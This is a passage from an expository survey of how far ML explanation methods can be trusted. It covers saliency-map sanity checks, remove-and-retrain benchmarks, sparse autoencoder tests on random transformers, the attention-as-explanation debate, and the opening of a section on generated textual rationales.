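People who use explanations at work are more positive than these experiments would suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, of whom 15 reported significant help from explanations and 11 reported moderate help. However, 15 of the 34 hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Only eight people didn't report significant or moderate help, so at least seven of those 15 must have reported a benefit from explanations they didn't know how to check.

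Respondents often chose a method for convenience. They could give several reasons, and 18 said the method was easy to use or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and ten that it had rigorous research behind it. Kaur's participants had also taken popularity as a sign of quality. To judge whether an explanation was correct, 15 respondents compared it with expert knowledge, which can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. Only four ran a user study.

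In Bansal's experiment, more people called the AI's assistance useful when they got adaptive explanations written by a person, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who got these explanations called the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and its confidence. The gap was 16 percentage points on the book reviews and 18 on the law questions.

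Some of the 34 may well be right about the benefit. Eighteen wanted explanations for debugging and 20 for understanding patterns in data, and careful study of a model has uncovered faults before. But someone could have answered that an explanation "helped significantly" either because it led them to a fault or because they merely found a chart convincing. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to plant known faults, as Kaur did, and compare how many people find them with and without the tool.

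## Do saliency maps depend on what the network learned?

The data scientists in Kaur's study were about as confident in scrambled charts as in correct ones, so we can't tell from users' confidence whether an explanation is right. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps against the network itself, without human participants. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so if a map shows how a trained network reached its output, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. A map that stays the same can't help a developer find a fault in the network, however sensible it looks.

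### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

In the parameter test, the researchers drew a saliency map for a trained network and a picture, replaced the weights of the top layer (the one that produces the class scores) with random numbers, and drew the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

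The data test keeps the training procedure the same but removes the relationship between pictures and labels. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a 3 might be labelled "7", and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They write that if explanations stayed the same when someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, those explanations could not have shown anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

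They used four measures to compare two maps:

- *Signed rank correlation* lists the pixels from the highest score to the lowest in each map and compares the two orders.
- *Unsigned rank correlation* does the same after dropping the minus signs.
- *Structural similarity*, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches.
- *Histogram-of-gradients similarity* compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

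### Which maps changed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed when the weights were random and when the labels were random. SmoothGrad's map also changed, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it became a noisy image of edges rather than pure noise.

Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's coarser one. In the parameter test, their maps hardly changed, even when every weight in the network was random. In the data test, Guided Backpropagation's map changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

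Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps for the trained network and for a copy with random weights were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor who found the trained network's map convincing would have found the other just as convincing, even though the random network had learned nothing about bones.

In the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the unsigned measures stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A made-up example with four pixels from a picture of a digit shows how both can happen.

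| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained network | Score | Gradient, random network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Edge of the stroke | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Stroke | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.36 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Stroke | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.50 |

Each pixel's score is its brightness times its gradient. The background has zero brightness, so it scores zero whatever the network computes, while the bright stroke usually gets large positive or negative scores. A map of the scores' absolute values therefore shows the digit for both networks. With the signs included, the two maps contradict each other, because every pixel that counts for the answer in one counts against it in the other. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying a picture by random numbers in place of gradients. The picture's structure dominated the result,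 especially when most of the pixels were zero.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the method passes the parameter test if one keeps the signs of the attributions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) accepts this reply, and Adebayo's own signed correlations agree with it. A developer who drops the signs to get a cleaner picture removes the part of the map that depends most on the network.

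### Edges without a network

An edge detector is an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data or classifier, yet its output closely resembled the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who see the outline of a bird in a map may take it as the reason the network classified the image as a bird, even though the same outline would have appeared without any network.

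They worked out why this can happen in a tiny network, which slides one filter of three by three weights over a grey picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output with respect to the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl}$$

where *w* stands for the nine weights and *a* is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a plain patch of sky, *a* has the same value at every position, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge *a* switches between 0 and 1, and the gradient changes with it. The edges show up in the map even if the nine weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers. For Guided Backpropagation they cite theoretical work by Weili Nie and others, who found that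 the method partly reconstructs the input picture.

Rudin describes a classifier that receives a photograph of a husky. An explainer draws one map of the evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky and another of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and the two maps look essentially the same. They show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them, so they can't explain why it chose the husky over the flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. That map would look just as good even if the maps were identical for every class and the classifier were always wrong.

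One picture doesn't show how often maps look alike for different classes, but the parameter test gives a reason to expect it from some methods. In a standard classifier, each class has its own weights in the top layer, and the classes share all the layers below. If a method's map stays the same when those top weights are randomized, it will also stay much the same when the class changes from "husky" to "flute". Developers can check for this by comparing the map for the right class with the maps for a few wrong ones.

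### A change that the network cancels

The parameter test changes the network and expects the map to change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had already tried the reverse, on the principle that a change which makes no difference to the network should make no difference to the map. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black background) to 1 (white ink). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the subtraction. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels and adds a constant *b*, called the bias, so the cancellation needs only a new bias:

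$$b_2=b_1-w^{T}m,\qquad w^{T}(x+m)+b_2=w^{T}x+b_1$$

Here *x* is the picture, *w* the unit's weights and *m* the shift, in this case −1 for every pixel. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate.

Suppose a unit computes 2*x* + 1 from a single background pixel whose value is 0, so the result is 1. After the shift, the pixel is −1 and the second network's bias is 3, so the result is still 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient-times-input gives the pixel a score of 0 in the first and −2 in the second.

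Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation each gave the same map for both networks, but gradient-times-input did not. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel at the dataset's lowest value, but not when it was all zeros. Zero means black background in the first dataset and white ink in the second, so a careful user would never have compared those two maps. Kindermans and colleagues agree that normalising the data would have fixed the problem for many of the methods.

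Their later experiments are harder to dismiss, because they used shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. They worked out which shift would make gradient-times-input draw a cat, limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed readable, and again cancelled it in the bias. Gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients, with either baseline, then showed a hand-drawn cat as the explanation of a digit. Anybody would notice the cat, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that people would notice a similar distortion in the explanation of a sound recording or a text. (Other researchers have altered the input itself to change a map, without touching the network.)

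Guided Backpropagation passed here but failed Adebayo's tests. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed here but passes the parameter test if the attributions keep their signs. Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass the next.

### Deleting the important pixels

None of these experiments shows whether the pixels a map marks are the ones that matter. A simple test is to delete those pixels and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that this simple test is misleading. They used ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most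 of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each deletion. For each method they ranked the pixels of every training and test picture, deleted the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, trained five new networks from scratch and averaged their accuracy. The better the map, the lower the accuracy should be. They used three collections of photographs and compared each method with a random choice of pixels and with an edge filter. These are some of their ImageNet results after deleting 90% of the pixels:

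| How the researchers chose the pixels to delete | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Plain gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random choice on all three collections at this level. Like SmoothGrad, the last two methods in the table draw maps of 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than a random choice, but ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the methods it builds on. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference, but they noticed that the two successful methods tended to delete whole objects.

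Plain gradients passed Adebayo's randomization tests, so a map can depend on the network's weights and still be worse than chance at finding the pixels that matter. These tests can rule out a method but can't show that it works.

One weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Accuracy may also stay high because other pixels carry the same information, so they tried several levels of deletion. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traces a bird's outline, deleting the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole, which may partly explain why such maps did worse than random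 deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test persistently favours blurry maps. The large gaps in the table may therefore partly reflect the shape of the holes.

### Can the randomization tests mislead?

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld think that Adebayo's choice of pictures determined some of the results. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they point out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, and that a typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle. Even an untrained network responds to that object, because there is little else to respond to. A correct map for the trained network may then resemble the map for the random one, and the resemblance is not evidence for or against the method.

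They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture:

- *Half digits*: they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was whole.
- *Digits with shapes*: they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.
- *Pairs of photographs*: they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a fixed list of five classes.

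Yona and Greenfeld compared plain gradients with Guided Backpropagation, and both passed the test. For the paired images, the trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both halves. They conclude that these results give no reason to prefer gradients to Guided Backpropagation, and that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, though, its map stayed the same with random weights while the gradient map changed, so it would not help a developer who wanted to know whether a network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and on a few examples. They agree with Adebayo that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the model.

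Binder and colleagues raise two technical objections to using the parameter test to rank methods. The first concerns structural similarity, which takes a patch *A* of one map and the matching patch *B* of the other and multiplies two factors. One factor compares their average values, and the other compares their patterns:

$$\text{pattern factor}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c}$$

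Here Var is the variance within a patch, Cov is the covariance of the two patches, and *c* is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which is the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps explain why they do so well.

Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. A correct map should then hardly change, and a method could do better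 on the test only by being less accurate. This objection defends methods whose maps change little in the early steps of the parameter test, but it does less to defend Guided Backpropagation, whose maps also stayed the same when every weight was random.

The group also covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred patches and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the group had helped invent. It passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The group admits that the test is imperfect. Blurred patches disturb a picture less than blank ones, but the test still has the weakness that Hooker found, because the group didn't retrain the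 network. In a test with retraining, on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients.

Binder and colleagues accept Adebayo's basic claim and recommend using the parameter test only as a yes-or-no check. Adebayo and colleagues had called their own paper a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Random language models

Other researchers have adopted the randomised comparison. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both of Adebayo's tests to networks that locate objects in pictures, and found that the explanations for one network, EfficientDet-D0, were high-quality and passed. More recent work has moved to language models and a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. A sparse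 autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to one concept a person can name, such as legal terminology.

Researchers check this on a large scale by having a language model read the passages that activate a latent most and write a description of it. They then measure how well the model can use the description to pick out the tokens that activate the latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to autoencoders for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The test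 could still produce a bad score, since the result was close to guessing when the team gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues suspect that the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern, much as a random image classifier preserves the outline of a bird. Another measurement did distinguish the models. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. They conclude that high average scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The problem isn't universal, since random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also distinguished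 trained models from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the explanation tool instead of the model (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). They trained autoencoders on real activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, but fixed part of each autoencoder at random values or kept its directions close to a random start. The restricted versions scored close to the normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of the descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for matching single latents to known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model without disturbing others. This is a weaker test than full randomisation, because the version that stayed close to its random start could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, and all the versions learned their remaining parts from data.

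Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the directions, mostly the ones that occurred most often. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, and in the simpler setting it found nearly all the directions. Heap and colleagues had used TopK, so a poor choice of autoencoder probably doesn't explain why their random models scored so well.

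## Do attention weights explain a language model's answer?

Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether people can read attention weights as reasons for a language model's answer. The weights seem more reliable than saliency maps because the model computes them and uses them to produce its answer. Researchers draw saliency maps afterward, and a poor method can produce one that depends little on the network.

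### One sentence and five weights

Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the review is "The acting was truly awful". An encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers, the word's hidden state. Most models in the early debate used a BiLSTM as the encoder. This is a network that runs through the text once in each direction, so a word's hidden state also depends on the words around it. An attention layer gives each hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>* a score *u<sub>t</sub>* and turns the scores into weights α<sub>*t*</sub> that add up to 1. The output is the probability *ŷ* that the review is positive:

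$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},\qquad \hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta\cdot h_t\Bigr)$$

Here θ holds the weights of the final layer, and σ converts any number into a probability. The term θ·*h<sub>t</sub>* is the evidence from one word's hidden state, and a negative value suggests a negative review. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Attention weight | Evidence, BiLSTM encoder | Evidence, each word on its own |
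|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | −2.0 | 0 |
| acting | 0.05 | −4.0 | 0 |
| was | 0.03 | −4.6 | 0 |
| truly | 0.10 | −4.4 | 0 |
| awful | 0.80 | −4.8 | −5.8 |

With the BiLSTM, the weighted total is −4.66 and the probability of a positive review is 0.01. A heatmap that shades words by weight would colour little except "awful", making that word look like the reason for the output.

Swapping the weights of "awful" and "was" changes the heatmap completely, but the probability stays at 0.01 because the BiLSTM has spread the negative evidence over the whole sentence. In the last column, where each word's evidence depends on that word alone, the same swap raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.46.

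### Very different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether real models behave like this. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain an output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different output. They trained BiLSTM models on seven two-way classification tasks, using texts that included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to answer questions about CNN news and short artificial stories.

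For the comparison, they used gradients and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five words make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three. Ranges in this table cover the two classes.

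| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, each word encoded on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth for explaining a model, and that noise from many unimportant words could lower τ. But on every task except the one with sentence pairs, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Noise alone doesn't explain this difference, because it would have lowered all the correlations.

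They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. For each text, a program searched for weights α̃ as far as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. For a two-way task the search is roughly

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. Swapping the weights of "awful" and "was" gives a JSD of 0.45. For a significant number of texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

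Hospital notes that indicated diabetes were an exception. A few words probably determine the output for those notes, and moving the weight away from those words changed it. Jain and Wallace also concede that the attention layer might never have produced the weights their search found, and that an output may have more than one good explanation.

### Removing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, which checked only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output. They left aside whether a hidden state still stands for its word. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. In the invented review, setting the weight of "awful" to zero raises the weight of "truly" from 0.10 to 0.50, but the probability of a positive review rises only to 0.02.

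Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Removing the item with the highest weight usually moved the output more than removing a random one. In most cases, though, the model's decision didn't change, even when the attention layer had only about ten sentences to weigh.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. They did the same with a ranking by gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Models that weighed hundreds of words at once often kept their decision until a large share of the words had been removed, and an explanation that long is of little use to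 a reader.

Without an encoder, decisions changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had also found much better agreement when each word was encoded on its own. The main difficulty in these models therefore seems to be the encoder, which mixes information from different words before the attention layer weighs them.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their search for alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights by a rule learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this rule and picked new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to keep a single output steady, which made its success unsurprising. The search didn't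 show that any single model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM models for six of the two-way tasks. They scored the models by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect model.

- *Uniform weights*: they gave every word the same weight and retrained the model. On the two news tasks F1 hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped both, because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. On diabetes F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
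- *Random seeds*: they trained eight models from different random starting values to see how much the weights normally vary. On short film-review sentences the weights were stable. On hospital notes without diabetes they varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less remarkable.
- *Diagnostic model*: they took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a small network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too.
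- *Trained adversary*: they trained a complete second model to copy the outputs of the original while moving its attention weights away.

For the adversary, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where *b* is the original model and *a* the adversary. TVD is the gap between their outputs, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and λ sets how much the second aim counts. This worked on all four remaining tasks. The adversaries' F1 scores were on a par with the originals', their outputs differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and the weights were 0.41 to 0.51 apart in JSD. So one model can produce very different weights for a whole dataset, though Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace's search had considerably exaggerated the effect.

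The diagnostic model favoured the original weights:

| Source of the imposed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

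The adversaries in this table used a larger λ than the close copies described above. On diabetes, the adversary was a poor copy, with an F1 of 0.690. IMDB gives the cleaner comparison because the adversary still scored 0.905 as a classifier. Even so, the small network did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the relationship between words and labels. This is a weaker claim than the one Jain and Wallace disputed. If the weights help a different network, they mark words that matter for the task, but the BiLSTM may still have reached its output in another way.

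### Two meanings of "explanation"

By "explanation", Jain and Wallace meant a faithful one, which identifies the words responsible for the output. If two heatmaps for the same output put nearly all the weight on different words, "waste" in one and "was" in the other, at least one of them is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers use "explanation" for a plausible account that need not be faithful. In that sense, a second explanation doesn't discredit the first. The proper test is to ask people whether they find an explanation plausible, which neither team did.

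The two teams nearly agree about explanation in the stricter sense. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a model's attention weights don't establish how it used its inputs if a copy can behave the same way with different weights. They write that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

### Hidden assumptions in tests of faithfulness

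Jacovi and Goldberg examined how researchers had been testing faithfulness, including in this dispute, and found three assumptions that few had stated:

- *The model assumption*: two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two matching models differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary relies on it.
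- *The prediction assumption*: a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace's search relies on this, and so does Kindermans' experiment with shifted digits.
- *The linearity assumption*: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Serrano and Smith's removals rely on this.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. Two programs can sort a list identically using different procedures, and the refused applicant's low income and missed payments counted against them more together than separately. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the linearity assumption, and they leave the debate over all three to later work.

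Jacovi and Goldberg also advise researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People need explanations because they don't know how the model reasoned, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Users' success at a task doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though every explanation was false.

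Researchers classed attention as inherently interpretable before anyone had tested whether it was. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence, just as a post-hoc explanation does.

Their last proposal is to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, instead of judging it either faithful or not. They argue that any explanation people can read is simpler than the model, so it must go wrong on some inputs, and critics will always find a counterexample. Jain and Wallace's results suit this approach, since attention was far more informative for notes that indicated diabetes than for posts about hockey and baseball.

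Jacovi and Goldberg did not propose a measure of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes one, defined relative to a stated set of changes to the input and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind the model saw in training. The second condition addresses a problem Hooker found, in which a network handled images with deleted pixels badly because it had never seen such images.

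### Attention in transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention layer. Current language models are transformers, which have many layers with several attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. OPT-1.3B, a small one, has 24 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 768 sets of weights for every token. Each layer also mixes information between tokens, as the BiLSTM did.

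A common shortcut is to average the weights over all heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that this can be quite inaccurate. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here *A<sub>ℓh</sub>*(*s*) is the weight that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to a piece of text *s*, and θ<sub>*ℓh*</sub> is a learned coefficient. AT2 learns the coefficients by deleting random pieces of text and recording how the probability of the model's answer changes. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the answer, while two others put high weights on unrelated words. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new answer,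 with far less computation. So the weights do contain usable information, but finding out which heads carry it took experiments on the model.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed the attention of four small language models towards articles, prepositions and punctuation. The weight on those tokens rose by 16–24%, but the models' predictions did not consistently improve. The evidence is thin because they ran two of the four models with only two random seeds each and confirmed the rise only at short distances.

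In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose attention heads by the effect of switching them off rather than by their attention weights. Switching off eight of these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task of identifying which claim more reports support. Switching off random sets of heads, matched for number and layer, lowered it by only 0.8 points.

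Attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model is told not to use a certain word. The average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed.

Measurements on current models support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness varies. In *ICE* (2026), gradients scored higher than attention for faithfulness with the LFM2 model in French (73.4% to 59.6%), but attention scored higher with Qwen in German (82.7% to 80.4%). *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026), a research review, still reports conflicting views.

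Developers still offer attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and shows the sentences with the highest attention weights, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter in defence of this approach. Its developers test these sentences by removing them and seeing whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith's results show why such a test also needs to compare attention with another way of ranking the sentences, because the sentences with the most weight may matter while others matter more.

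## When a system gives its reasons in words, are they its reasons?

Attention weights are at least part of the computation that produces a model's output, but a written explanation may play no part in it. From 2016 on, several research groups built systems that output an answer together with a rationale, a reason given in words. Most of these systems used a text generator trained to produce explanations similar to ones people had written or spoken. Critics object that such a generator learns what people say in a given situation, and that nothing ensures that its sentences reflect the calculation behind the answer.

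Lipton raised this objection in 2016 about a system by Samantha Krening and others. In that system, one model learned to act and a second turned the first model's internal state into explanations of strategy. Because the second model had learned to imitate human players, Lipton warned that its text "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions", however plausible it sounded. Two of Krening's co-authors, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, soon built a similar system and defended it on other grounds.

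### Captions for birds

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes introspection, which explains how a model reaches its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, while a justification would mention the bird's red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues explicitly chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

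Their system starts with a classifier that recognises 200 North American bird species with 84% accuracy. A text generator receives the species that the classifier picked, along with the numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It learned from a collection of 11,788 photographs with five human descriptions each. These descriptions were not written as explanations, and many don't separate one species from another, since plenty of birds are white with grey wings. The researchers therefore trained another network to guess the species from a sentence alone, and rewarded the generator whenever its sentence made that guess easier. Training minimises

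$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\bigl[\,p(C\mid\tilde w)\,\bigr]$$

where *L<sub>R</sub>* is the penalty for straying from the human descriptions, *w̃* is a sentence that the generator produces, *p(C | w̃)* is the probability that the sentence-reading network gives to the correct species *C*, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five systems wrote about 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78. A version that knew only the species and never saw the photograph came second, with an average of 2.92, and a version that described the photograph without knowing the species averaged 3.11. Random ranking would have given every system an average of about 3, so the full system's lead is small.

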